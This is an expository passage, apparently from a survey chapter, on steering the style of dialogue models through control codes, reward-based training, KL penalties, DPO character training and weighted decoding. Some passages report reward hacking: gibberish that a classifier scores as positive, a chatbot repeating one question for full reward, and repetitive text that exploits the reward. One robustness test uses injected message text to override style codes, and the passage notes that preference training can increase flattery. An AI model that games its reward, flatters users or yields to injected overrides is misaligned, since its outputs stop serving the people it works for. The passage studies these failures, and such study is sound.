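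In *Controllable Dialogue Generation with Disentangled Multi-grained Style Specification and Attribute Consistency Reward*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2021) tried to make replies follow the control codes more closely in two ways. They added a layer that turns the codes into a plan for each word before another layer chooses the words. They then trained the model further with a reward for matching the codes. A program measured each attribute of the model's reply and gave one point for a match. For attributes with three levels, such as relatedness, a reply one level away from the target earned half a point.

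The table gives the percentage of PersonaChat replies that matched their codes. In the first three columns of figures, the codes describe the reply a person gave. In the last column, the researchers tried every possible value of each code.

| Attribute | Codes added to the history | With the planning layer | With the layer and the reward | With both, every value tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or not | 92.6 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 |
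| Length | 81.1 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 82.5 |
| Sentiment | 76.2 | 75.1 | 84.3 | 78.2 |
| Relatedness | 63.5 | 70.0 | 73.9 | 61.4 |
| Specificity | 54.5 | 64.5 | 75.1 | 65.8 |

The reward helped most with sentiment and specificity, where ordinary training had left much room to improve. It also raised relatedness, but when the code could take any value, the model still missed the relatedness target in more than a third of cases. Allowing any value is closer to real use, because a user may ask for something that doesn't suit the conversation. Human judges found the reward-trained replies richer in content but slightly less readable and less coherent.

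A better base model did not solve the problem by itself. When Hu and colleagues added codes to the input of BART, a pretrained language model, length accuracy rose to 90.4%, but relatedness accuracy stayed at 62.6%.

### A code with a strength

Politeness comes in degrees, and a small set of codes can't represent the differences within each category. Niu and Bansal instead used a single politeness token. During training, they multiplied the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) by their classifier's politeness score for the reply, and placed the result before the dialogue history. When using the model, the developer chooses the score, which can be an intermediate value such as 0.7.

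People rated the replies 3.63 for politeness on a five-point scale, compared with 3.11 for the same dialogue model without the code. They rated dialogue quality 3.39 with the code and 3.42 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The method avoided the loss of quality that came from mixing in a language model trained only on polite lines.

Niu and Bansal also compared the scaled token with an earlier version that had three separate codes, for scores below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, and above 0.8.

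| Requested style | Politeness rating, scaled token | Politeness rating, three codes |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 3.70 | 3.52 |
| Neutral | 3.15 | 3.09 |
| Rude | 1.19 | 2.93 |

With three codes, people could barely tell "rude" replies from neutral ones, while the scaled token's rude replies were close to the bottom of the scale. The size of this difference is surprising because the classifier scored the scaled token's rude replies at 0.25 on average, about as far from neutral as the polite ones at 0.72. The two versions gave much more similar results for politeness, the style most developers would want.

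### Training with and without the label

A developer may want a style in some conversations and none in others, but a model always trained with a control code can do worse when the code is missing. Smith and colleagues therefore tried what they call style dropout, which leaves the code off some training examples. They trained three versions of the pretrained 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot on conversations whose style their classifier had labelled. C100 was trained with a style code on every example, C75 with a code on three-quarters of them, and C0 with none.

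The table shows how the versions performed on BlendedSkillTalk conversations when the researchers asked for all 217 styles equally often. A separate language model calculated the perplexity of the replies. In the human test, people talked to the chatbot, guessed its style from five options and rated how human it seemed from 1 to 5.

| Model | Label in use | Match according to the classifier | Perplexity | Correct human guesses | Humanness |
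|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C100 | Yes | 14.0% | 4.33 | 41.3% | 3.86 |
| C100 | No | 0.4% | 4.03 | not tested | not tested |
| C75 | Yes | 11.7% | 4.23 | 34.9% | 3.77 |
| C75 | No | 0.5% | 3.76 | 18.2% | 4.10 |
| C0 | No | 0.5% | 3.63 | 14.2% | 4.06 |

Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time among 217 styles and 20% among five, so people recognised the styles well above chance, though they were still wrong more often than right. The human test covered only ten common styles, five positive and five negative, so it is weak evidence about the rare ones. Dropout worked as intended, because C75 came closer to C0's perplexity than C100 did when no label was given, and its control was only slightly weaker.

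The chatbot C75 seemed less human when it had a style to follow, perhaps because a style that shows in every reply seems artificial. Its humanness rating fell from 4.10 to 3.77, a statistically significant drop. The changes in empathy, relevance and engagingness were not statistically significant.

The control was uneven. In response to the remark that you can't love someone else until you love yourself, C75's "Cowardly" reply expressed a fear of commitment, but its "Frightening" reply was a warm agreement that you have to be happy with yourself first.

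The number of training examples for each style also mattered. When Smith and colleagues requested styles in the same proportions as in the training data, so that common styles came up more often, C100's match rate doubled to 27.8%. They had not balanced the styles before training, and suggest that repeating examples of the rare ones could help.

The classifier's scores should be treated with some caution, because a classifier trained on the same Image-Chat labels had also labelled the training data. On Image-Chat conversations, the classifier identified the requested style in 18.4% of C100's replies, but the assigned style in only 13.0% of the replies people wrote. C100 probably learned the words and phrases that the classifier associates with each style, and used them more consistently than people do.

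### Attribute scores for chat assistants

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied conditional training to an NVIDIA chat assistant with 43 billion weights. The codes are ordinary text in the prompt, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9", with a whole number from 0 to 9 for each of seven attributes. The first labels came from Open Assistant, a public collection of 48,800 conversations in which volunteers had scored the replies.

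Training had four steps. Dong and colleagues first trained a model to predict the seven scores from a prompt and a reply. They used it to score Open Assistant again, along with 348,600 conversations from another collection that had no scores. They then trained the assistant to write each reply given its prompt and scores, with the same loss as above. Finally, they asked the assistant for replies of the highest quality, scored what it wrote, and trained it again on those replies with their new scores, even when these were lower than requested.

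The quality score was the most useful. GPT-4 compared each assistant's answers to 80 prompts with those of ChatGPT-3.5. An assistant trained on Open Assistant without any scores reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's total, and adding the human scores raised this to 96.2%. With scores, a model can learn from both good and bad replies and then produce only good ones, instead of imitating both.

Replacing the human scores with the model's predictions raised the result from 98.1% to 102.7%, probably because a single model scores more consistently than a group of volunteers. Weak labels can therefore be an improvement when the original labels are inconsistent. The complete system reached 104.2%, but GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, and SteerLM's were 60% longer than ChatGPT's. Twelve human judges also preferred SteerLM, but the difference could be due to chance.

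The evidence for control over style is thinner. On 100 conversations chosen to provoke offensive replies, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased the average toxicity classifier score from 0.06 to 0.10, out of a maximum of 1. Dong and colleagues tested humour with only two prompts. When asked for a good way to spend a day, the assistant gave a list of activities at low settings and "By spending it with you, of course!" at the highest. The humour code also changed what the assistant said about its own abilities. When asked for a joke with humour at 6 or below, it claimed not to know any.

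*HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and combined Open Assistant with a new set of human scores to predict nine attributes. A follow-up, *HelpSteer2* (2024), notes that the original training doesn't ensure that a reply has the requested scores, the same weakness that had affected the relatedness code. To address this, SteerLM 2.0 first has the trained model write several replies to each prompt. A second model, which predicts scores from replies, then supplies p(a | x, y), and Bayes' rule gives the probabilities that the replies should have under the requested scores. Further training of the first model reduces the KL divergence between those probabilities and its own.

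Numerical codes can also make the text worse. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) compared several methods on dialogue, and its version of SteerLM moved far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity. A model given written feedback from GPT-3.5 instead of numbers stayed close to the starting model. This version of SteerLM was trained differently from the original, so the result may not apply to the model NVIDIA released.

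### Adding an attribute later

The main limitation of control codes is that a model cannot follow a code it was not trained on. A developer who has codes for politeness and humour and now wants sarcasm must label examples of sarcasm and train the model again. Retraining takes especially heavy computation when the codes are introduced in pretraining, as in CTRL, which took about two weeks to train on 256 processor cores.

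A classifier can reduce the labelling work by labelling ordinary conversations automatically. Smith and colleagues point out that their method should therefore work for any set of styles that a reasonable classifier can recognise. The developer still has to find labelled examples for the classifier and retrain the language model.

Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026), in *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice*, also trained their model without existing conversations. Their chatbot plays a recruiter and has codes for the difficulty of its language (six levels), whether it is emotionally charged, and whether it is negative, neutral or positive. That makes 36 combinations, which would be hard to find in any collection of interviews. To create training data, they had the model answer open-ended questions under randomly chosen codes, then labelled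 its answers with automatic measures. They report that training on these answers made the model follow the codes better.

Their system also chooses the codes during a conversation, using logical rules based on the stage of the interview and the user's recent language. In the second stage, for example, if the user's last three turns reached an intermediate level but no higher, the rules select the code for elementary language. Because the rules are separate from the model, a developer can change the strategy without retraining, as long as the new strategy uses the same codes.

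Another way to address the problem is to use a description as the code, so that a user can combine familiar words in new ways. *Introspective X Training* (2026) compares models trained with five fixed quality labels to models trained with written critiques of each text. With the second kind, a user describes the output they want in a critique instead of choosing one of the five labels, which makes the control code close to a written instruction.

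In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept a fixed set of codes but made it large enough to describe attributes that nobody had planned for. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's activations into many features, most of them inactive on any one word. From 65,536 features they discarded those that were unclear, too rare or too common, and grouped the rest into 844 units. A program then labelled every short segment of the pretraining text with its active units and some inactive ones, so no person had to label any text.

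Their main model, Mancelle-3B, reads these codes through a separate part of the network, which the text cannot alter. An ordinary model infers what kind of text it is writing from the text so far, so a few sentences in another style can change what it writes next. A code that the text can't alter makes the model much less dependent on that earlier text. Castillo and colleagues also joined pieces of unrelated documents during training. This made the earlier text a poorer guide to what came next, so the codes became more useful for prediction.

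A developer can add an attribute by finding the right mixture of the 844 units in one of two ways. The first is to compare the units active in texts with and without the attribute, using 144 examples that a language model can write. The second is to write a one-sentence description, which a small trained component converts into a mixture. Neither requires retraining the main model. In a test with 50 concepts, replies were scored from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared. The method using examples scored about 1.3, and the method using a description scored about 1.2.

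These codes were hard to override. Castillo and colleagues had another model write additions to the user's message that were meant to remove the requested concept from the reply. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its score with the examples and 88% with the sentence. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model of similar size that received the concept as a written instruction, kept 26%. The researchers also trained Pythia, an older open model, to follow a SteerLM-style list of the same units in its prompt, and it kept 73%. Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from training on codes, and pretraining with a separate channel seems to add to it.

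Mancelle-3B is small, and its replies were worse overall than those of Qwen, which had trained on more than 20 times as much text. Labelling took 5–10% of the computing budget, even though the training text was limited and the model trained on it nearly ten times over. With enough text to use each document only once, labelling would need about half as much computation as pretraining.

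## Reinforcement learning: rewarding the wanted style

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from replies it writes itself, rather than from the replies already written and labelled by somebody else that control codes rely on. The model answers a training prompt, a scoring program gives the answer a number (the reward), and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with high rewards more likely. For example, to train a model to be polite, a developer does not need a large set of polite dialogues, but does need a scoring program that can detect politeness in whatever the model produces, including text that no person would write.

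### A classifier as the reward

Niu and Bansal used their politeness classifier as the reward in a system called Polite-RL. The dialogue model reads a history x from a film script and samples a reply y, and the classifier estimates the probability R that the reply is polite. The reinforcement part of the loss is

L_RL = −(R − 0.5) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the classifier scores the reply 0.9, the multiplier is 0.4, and reducing the loss makes each word of the reply more probable. If the score is 0.1, the multiplier is −0.4 and each word becomes less probable. Without the 0.5 baseline, every multiplier would be positive and training would also encourage rude replies, only less strongly. The method has to use the probabilities of the sampled words because ordinary training can't trace an error back through a random choice.

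L_RL does not measure whether the reply fits the conversation, so Niu and Bansal added twice L_RL to the ordinary loss, which rewards predicting the reply in the script. They needed no labels beyond those used to train the classifier. People rated the replies 3.50 for politeness, about the same as replies generated with the scaled politeness token, and dialogue quality did not fall.

A reward for politeness suits remarks that leave little room for a polite reply. The natural answer to "What's your name?" is a name, and a model that must match a high politeness score may answer absurdly. Niu and Bansal wanted the model to be as polite as it could while still sounding natural.

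They also tried replacing the baseline of 0.5 with the score of the model's own most probable reply, so that a sampled reply earned a positive reward only if it was politer, but the results were worse. They suspect that this baseline pushes the model towards a few generic, very polite replies.

Each trained Polite-RL model learns one style. To get a rude version, the developer reverses the sign of the reward and trains again, whereas a single model with the scaled token gave polite, neutral and rude replies. Niu and Bansal suggested combining the two methods by rewarding replies that match a label in the input, much as Hu and colleagues later did with their control codes.

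### Learning the reward from people's choices

A classifier still needs labelled text, which may not exist for the wanted attribute. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the reward model on human choices instead. In their style experiments, the language model continued passages from books, so the experiments don't test whether a reply answers another speaker.

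A version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, trained further on books, was given an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and generated four short continuations. A contractor picked the most positive and happy one or, in a separate experiment, the most vividly descriptive. The team had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another and their scores drifted as the model changed.

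The next step is to fit a reward model r, which gives any continuation a score. If y_b is the continuation that the person chose, the loss for one comparison is

loss(r) = −log [ exp(r(x, y_b)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + … + exp(r(x, y₄))) ]

The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's choice. If all four scores are equal, this probability is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen continuation scores 1 and the others 0, the probability rises to 0.48 and the loss falls to 0.74. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the team rescaled the rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's text.

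Finally, they trained the language model on a modified reward. Write ρ for the model before this training (the base model, p in the earlier formulas) and π for the model in training. Then

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

The average of the logarithm over the model's outputs is the KL divergence from ρ to π, so β sets the size of the KL penalty. The contractors judged only style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. During training, a program adjusted β to reach a chosen divergence, 10 for positive text and 6 for descriptive text.

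When the model was trained with 5,000 comparisons for each style, people preferred it to the original 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. Using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. Collecting new comparisons as the model improved didn't help either, so the developer can gather them all before training starts.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to maximise the score of a sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews. People preferred the model trained on human choices over the classifier-trained one 77% of the time. The classifier-trained model sometimes wrote as if it were reviewing a product. It continued a tense scene, in which a woman rises "as calmly as possible", with "I love this. I love this whole room." The human-trained model tended to mention smiles, which appear in seven of its nine sample continuations for three excerpts.

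It managed this with inconsistent labels. Two contractors picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time on the sentiment task, where chance would give 25%. An author and a contractor agreed 44% of the time, and two authors 62%. (These figures come from the detailed breakdown in the appendix. The main text gives 38% for authors and contractors.)

The same workforce also supplied both the training choices and the judgments behind the win rates, so the win rates may partly reflect that group's habits. In a related summarising experiment, the trained model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the contractors preferred its summaries to human ones at least 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some contractors were checking for copying because it was a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate.

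### What the KL penalty does

The best possible result of this training has an exact formula. For a given x, the aim is to find the π that maximises

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β KL(π, ρ)

where the average is over replies drawn from π. Now define a new distribution

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β log Z. When we put this into J(π), the terms containing ρ cancel, leaving

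J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The maximum is therefore at π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues (2022) interpret the original model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it.

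Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability, r = log p(a | x, y). Then exp(r/β) is p(a | x, y) raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, π* is the distribution that Bayes' formula gives for conditioning on an attribute. With β = 0.5, the classifier's probability is squared, which amounts to counting politeness twice. The table applies the formula to the three replies at the counter, whose original probabilities were 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

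| β | "What do you want?" | "How can I help?" | "Good morning, how may I help you?" | Replies judged polite | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 39% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 52% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 66% | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 88% | 2.59 |

Lowering β weakens the penalty and concentrates probability on the highest-scoring reply, so the model repeats itself. At β = 0.1, it gives the same greeting more than nine times in ten, although "How can I help?" is also polite.

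All three replies in the table are sensible, but a real model can also learn to produce nonsense that the reward scores too highly. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model with the review classifier as the reward and no penalty. It produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", much the same for every excerpt, and the classifier rated them 99.97% likely to be positive. The model still produced gibberish when they added a reward for varied text.

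Their reward was the logarithm of the odds, log [p / (1 − p)], which has no upper limit. The nonsense scored about 8. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the original probability of such a string by e⁸, or about 3,000, before rescaling. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 5 × 10³⁴, so a string that the original model would practically never write can become the most likely output.

A coding error reversed the reward, but the penalty still kept the model's output close to natural language. The contractors had been told to mark down sexually explicit text, so while the researchers were asleep, the model learned to write such text fluently, whatever the excerpt.

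In practice, training may end before the model gets close to π*. Ziegler and colleagues still found a significant gap after two million continuations, and more training largely closed it. Stopping early also limits how far the model moves from its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same KL divergence, an explicit penalty gives a higher reward-model score than early stopping, but no improvement in the quality that the score is meant to measure.

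### Rewards over a whole conversation

Some attributes, such as repetition, show only over several turns. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh and colleagues (2019) had a chatbot talk to a fixed copy of itself and scored the conversations. They kept the conversations to seven turns because longer ones tended to go off topic. The chatbot had learned from 109,000 Reddit conversations, none of which needed a style label.

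They tested five rewards. Two used classifiers to reward positive sentiment and penalise toxicity. The other three used simpler measures to reward questions, reward similarity in meaning to the other speaker's remark, and penalise words the chatbot had used in earlier turns.

Rewarding individual words makes it hard to work out which of them deserves credit for a good conversation. The chatbot chose from 20,000 words at every step. But its network first produced a list of numbers summarising the coming reply and then wrote the words from it, so Saleh and colleagues applied the reward to both stages. They compared this hierarchical method with one that rewarded only the choice of words. A hundred crowdworkers took part in the human evaluations, which gave these average ratings:

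| Reward | Quality, words only | Quality, hierarchical | Variety, words only | Variety, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | 2.39 | 3.27 | 2.45 | 4.47 |
| Less repetition | 2.74 | 3.00 | 4.28 | 4.41 |
| Less toxicity | 2.71 | 2.76 | 4.06 | 4.34 |
| Positive sentiment | 2.80 | 2.72 | 3.90 | 4.32 |
| Similarity to the other speaker | 2.71 | 2.51 | 3.86 | 3.67 |

The largest difference was for questions. The word-level chatbot had learned to ask the same question repeatedly, which earned the full reward every time. People talked to it for longer than to any of the other nine, even though they gave it the lowest quality rating, so chat length is a doubtful sign of enjoyment.

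See and colleagues had too few repetitive replies to train a control code for repetition. Reinforcement learning avoids this shortage because a chatbot often repeats itself during training, which produces the examples that the reward discourages. The hierarchical method was less successful with relatedness, the other attribute that their codes failed to control. It made replies more similar to the other speaker's remarks, but people rated that version lowest for quality of the method's five versions.

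A model can also learn from conversations that have already taken place. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques and colleagues (2019) used a fixed collection of chats between people and chatbots. They took rewards from cues in the chats, such as positive sentiment in users' messages, so nobody had to label anything. The model learned to estimate how much reward would eventually follow from each possible next word.

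A model learning offline can't try a new reply and see how the user reacts, so nothing corrects it if it overestimates how good a reply is when that reply never occurs in the collection. A KL penalty reduces this risk by keeping the model near familiar language, and Ziegler and colleagues adopted theirs from this line of work. When Saleh and colleagues compared several techniques using all five of their rewards together, people rated the offline method below even the chatbots that had no reinforcement learning.

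### Rewarding several attributes at once

With a separate reward for each of two attributes, a developer can train a model to produce both without finding text that has both. The obvious method is to add the rewards together, but training may then favour the easier attribute. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (de Langis, Koo and Kang, 2024) compared five ways to combine rewards, using Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The model continued tweets, film reviews and encyclopaedia articles from their first four words, so this study didn't test dialogue either.

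Each style needed its own classifier, trained on its own labelled dataset. The results for text that should be both negative and informal were:

| How the rewards are combined | Negative | Informal | Both | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of probabilities | 45.6% | 59.3% | 38.5% | 76.6 |
| Sum of calibrated probabilities | 45.9% | 66.1% | 19.0% | 73.5 |
| Sum of raw classifier scores | 56.3% | 74.5% | 52.7% | 98.9 |
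| Plus or minus one for each style | 62.0% | 76.0% | 56.8% | 32.3 |
| Dynamic weighting | 65.9% | 76.7% | 60.3% | 31.5 |

Calibration adjusts a classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right. With calibrated probabilities, the model often satisfied only one reward at a time, since the two styles appeared together less often than they would by chance.

Dynamic weighting gives more weight to the style furthest from its target. If a classifier gives a wanted style probability p, that style adds 1 − p times its weight to the reward when p is above 0.5, and subtracts that amount otherwise. For a two-way classifier, the weight is also proportional to 1 − p, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. A text that scores 0.9 for negative and 0.3 for informal has the same average probability as one that scores 0.6 for both, but the first gets a reward of −0.60 and the second gets +0.40.

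Oddly, the formula gives a text scoring 0.99 for both styles a reward of only 0.01. Exaggerating a style that the classifier already recognises therefore doesn't raise the reward. The plus-or-minus-one reward also doesn't rise for scores above 0.5, and these two methods had by far the lowest perplexities. Removing the incentive to exaggerate probably helped to keep the text fluent. The accuracy figures are less certain, because the classifiers that supplied the rewards also scored the results. De Langis and colleagues discarded training runs with a KL divergence above 20 because they had found that large values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

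A similar problem affects methods that generate a group of replies to each prompt and rescale each reward relative to the group's average. Suppose politeness and brevity each earn one point, and the model writes two replies. If the first earns nothing and the second earns one point, rescaling the totals gives −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both points, rescaling gives the same two numbers, so being polite and brief counts no more than being polite alone. *GDPO* (2026) avoids this by rescaling each reward separately before adding them, so the second reply scores 0.71 for one attribute and 1.41 for both. Its tests include a tool-calling task with rewards for format and correctness, and the same arithmetic applies to styles.

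### Training an assistant's character

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It uses the formula for π* in reverse. If a model is the best possible answer to some reward, we can recover the reward from the model, as β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] plus a term that is the same for every reply to x. That term cancels when we compare two replies. For a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) gives the loss as

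loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / ρ(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / ρ(y_l | x)] )

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The developer needs only pairs of replies, and training on them is as simple as ordinary fine-tuning.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) produced such pairs without asking anyone to compare replies. They gave eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic, remorseful and loving ones, to three openly available chat models with at most 8 billion weights each. For each character they wrote about ten first-person statements. One of the humorous character's statements is about finding thoughtful ways to add levity to serious subjects.

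The preferred replies came from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which was given the statements and answered a set of prompts in character. The rejected replies were the answers that the model in training gave to the same prompts without the statements. The prompts combined an existing collection with new ones that tended to bring out the character. The team wrote a few new prompts for each statement, and another model generated more.

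After DPO, the trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as letters and biographies, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Training on these texts strengthened the character. In one test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, the trained model continued it, and a classifier tried to identify the character from the continuation. On an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, the Llama version scored 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after the further training.

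The training mostly changed the style of the replies. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model refused in one short sentence. The sarcastic version also refused, but joked about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the loving version gently suggested healthier approaches.

GLM 4.5 Air, acting as judge, rated the trained characters more coherent than the same characters produced by written instructions in 89% of comparisons for Llama but only 57% for Gemma. The same model had written the preferred replies used in training, so its ratings may be biased towards its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend human raters. The preferred and rejected replies also come from different models, so training may pass on other habits of the larger model along with the character.

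DPO may also suppress a style without removing it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal patterns associated with a character survive later training, and that most of the drop in their expression happens at the DPO stage. Preference training can have other unwanted effects, such as making a model more likely to flatter its users.

### What a new attribute costs

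The 5,000 comparisons that Ziegler and colleagues used for one style would cost about $1,250 at a minute per comparison and $15 an hour. A hundred combinations of style and topic would cost $125,000 if each needed its own set. These sums leave out the effort of finding reliable workers, which can exceed the cost of the labels when the set is small. Comparing dialogues would also take longer than comparing single sentences. Generating replies costs little, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out, so it makes sense to generate many and have people compare only the most informative pairs.

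Models now produce much of the preference data. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, describes assembling over 200,000 preference pairs, using a leading language model to judge replies and supply the preferred ones. *EngGPT2* (2026) pairs replies from a model with 32 billion weights with replies from one with 0.6 billion, treating the larger model's as preferred. This needs no judge, but it teaches general quality rather than a particular style, because the larger model isn't necessarily more polite or more cheerful.

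The method of Maiya and colleagues requires people to write only about ten statements and some prompts for each style. It needs a model that can already produce the style on request. If no model can, people still have to supply the examples or the choices.

A written criticism can give the model more information than a preference. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter (a small module added to a frozen model) for each of four manners: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. The adapted model answers a request, and a larger model explains what to change and what to keep. The frozen model then receives this criticism and a description of the manner, and the adapter learns to match the frozen model's probabilities for each next word of the answer. If the larger model finds nothing to improve, the answer adds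 nothing to the loss, so training doesn't keep making a reply warmer when it is already warm enough.

Developers can combine two adapters without training a third. For a warm, concise reply, a typical mixture might add 0.75 each of the warm and concise adapters and subtract 0.25 each of the impersonal and thorough ones. Shen and colleagues report that, for selected pairs of styles, mixtures matched the requested combination better than single adapters did, according to a model judge. They still had to tune the proportions for each pair, but tuning takes far less data than training on a new set of preferences.

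AI judges make mistakes, and a small number of human choices can help correct them. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) simulates this by reversing 40% of the preferences in a dataset at random and then restoring the original labels for a fifth of the examples. For a set of 5,000 comparisons, that would mean 1,000 human choices, at a cost of about $250 at the rate above. Real judges may be harder to correct because their errors can follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, and the pattern may differ between styles.

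## Changing the odds of the next word while the model writes

Control codes and reinforcement learning both change the model's weights, so a new style usually means more training. Weighted decoding leaves the model frozen. At each step the model computes its probabilities for the next word as usual, and a separate program raises or lowers some of them before choosing. (The programs work on tokens, but whole words make simpler examples.)

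### Bonus points for certain words

See and colleagues tried weighted decoding on the same PersonaChat chatbot that they had trained with control codes. Their program keeps the 20 best partial replies at each step and extends each of them with every possible next word w. The score of the extended reply is

score(y₁ … yₜ₋₁ w) = score(y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + log p(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + Σ λᵢ fᵢ(w)

Each feature fᵢ is a number that a program can compute for the word, such as its rarity or whether the speaker has already used it. The weight λᵢ sets how much that feature counts. Adding λf to a log-probability multiplies the probability by e^(λf), so the effect grows quickly as the weight increases. If two words have rarities of 0.8 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a weight of 3 multiplies the odds of the rarer word over the more common one by about 6, and a weight of 10 by about 400.

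The table shows the replies to "Yes, I'm studying law at the moment" as the weight on rarity rises.

| Weight | Average rarity | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.6% | "Oh" |
| 0 | 17.1% | "That sounds like a lot of fun!" |
| 3 | 18.3% | The same remark, then a question about how long the person has been a student |
| 7 | 38.5% | "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test" |
| 10 | 71.9% | "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao…" |

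When the bonus for rarity has a weight of 3, the reply adds an apt question. At 7 the reply is still about studying but makes no sense, and at 10 the bonus outweighs nearly everything the model has learned about English. The weight at which replies became nonsense varied between remarks, so a weight that works in one conversation can produce nonsense in another.

The control code for specificity was safer but weaker, and raised the average rarity of replies to the law student only from 16.8% to 24.4%. In a separate test, people compared conversations with each version to conversations without specificity control. They found the weighted version more interesting 84% of the time at a weight of 6 and 76% at a weight of 4, compared with 56% for the control code. The weight of 4 also made the chatbot less fluent and less sensible.

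See and colleagues conclude that learned control is safer where the model can learn it, because training teaches the model to follow the control code while fitting the conversation. Weighted decoding also needs a feature of individual words, which may be a poor substitute for the attribute being controlled. To encourage questions, they gave a bonus to words such as "who" and "how", but a large bonus produced "Who? When? How?". A penalty on the same words discouraged harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit". They used the control code for questions instead.

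Weighted decoding is more useful than control codes when there are no examples to learn from, because it works with anything a program can compute. PersonaChat had too little repetition for a model to learn a control code for it, but a program can easily check whether a pair of words has appeared before. Weighted decoding can then penalise repeated pairs, and an infinite penalty bans the repeated words. Penalising these pairs improved people's ratings on every aspect of the conversation that the researchers measured.

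Weighted decoding could also control relatedness, which the control code had failed to do. It favoured words similar in meaning to the other person's last remark. Asked whether it often got coffee, the uncontrolled chatbot said that it did when it wasn't playing the piano. With a weight of 5 on similarity, it answered "I do, usually at starbucks", and with a weight of 11 it listed drinks. But people did not prefer the more related replies. At a weight of 5, the rating for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41 out of 4.

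### Averaging with a polite model

Politeness depends on phrasing as well as on single words, so a language model trained on polite text can supply better scores than a word list. In Niu and Bansal's Fusion, the probability of each next word is a weighted average:

p(w) = α p_dialogue(w) + (1 − α) p_polite(w)

Suppose a word has a probability of 0.02 in the dialogue model and 0.20 in the polite one. With α = 0.7, its combined probability is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.074, nearly four times the dialogue model's probability. Niu and Bansal set α to 0.5, which would give 0.11.

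The polite model's input includes only the reply so far, not the conversation, so it gives high probability to words that polite people often use. Averaging the two models' probabilities can leave such a word fairly likely even when the dialogue model gives it almost no chance. If the dialogue model gives a word a probability of only 0.0001 because it is unrelated to the conversation, the average at α = 0.7 can still be about 0.06.

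Sampling from the weighted average of the two models' probabilities is the same as drawing each word from the polite model with a probability of 0.3. The chance that a ten-word reply contains no words drawn from the polite model is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Once an irrelevant word is in the reply, both models continue from it. In two of the four sample conversations in Niu and Bansal's paper, one about a song and the other about a twisted smile, Fusion replies "you're a good man".

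### Multiplying instead of averaging

Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them, so an irrelevant word stays unlikely no matter how polite it is. But using the rule requires estimating, from an unfinished reply, the chance that the whole reply will have the attribute.

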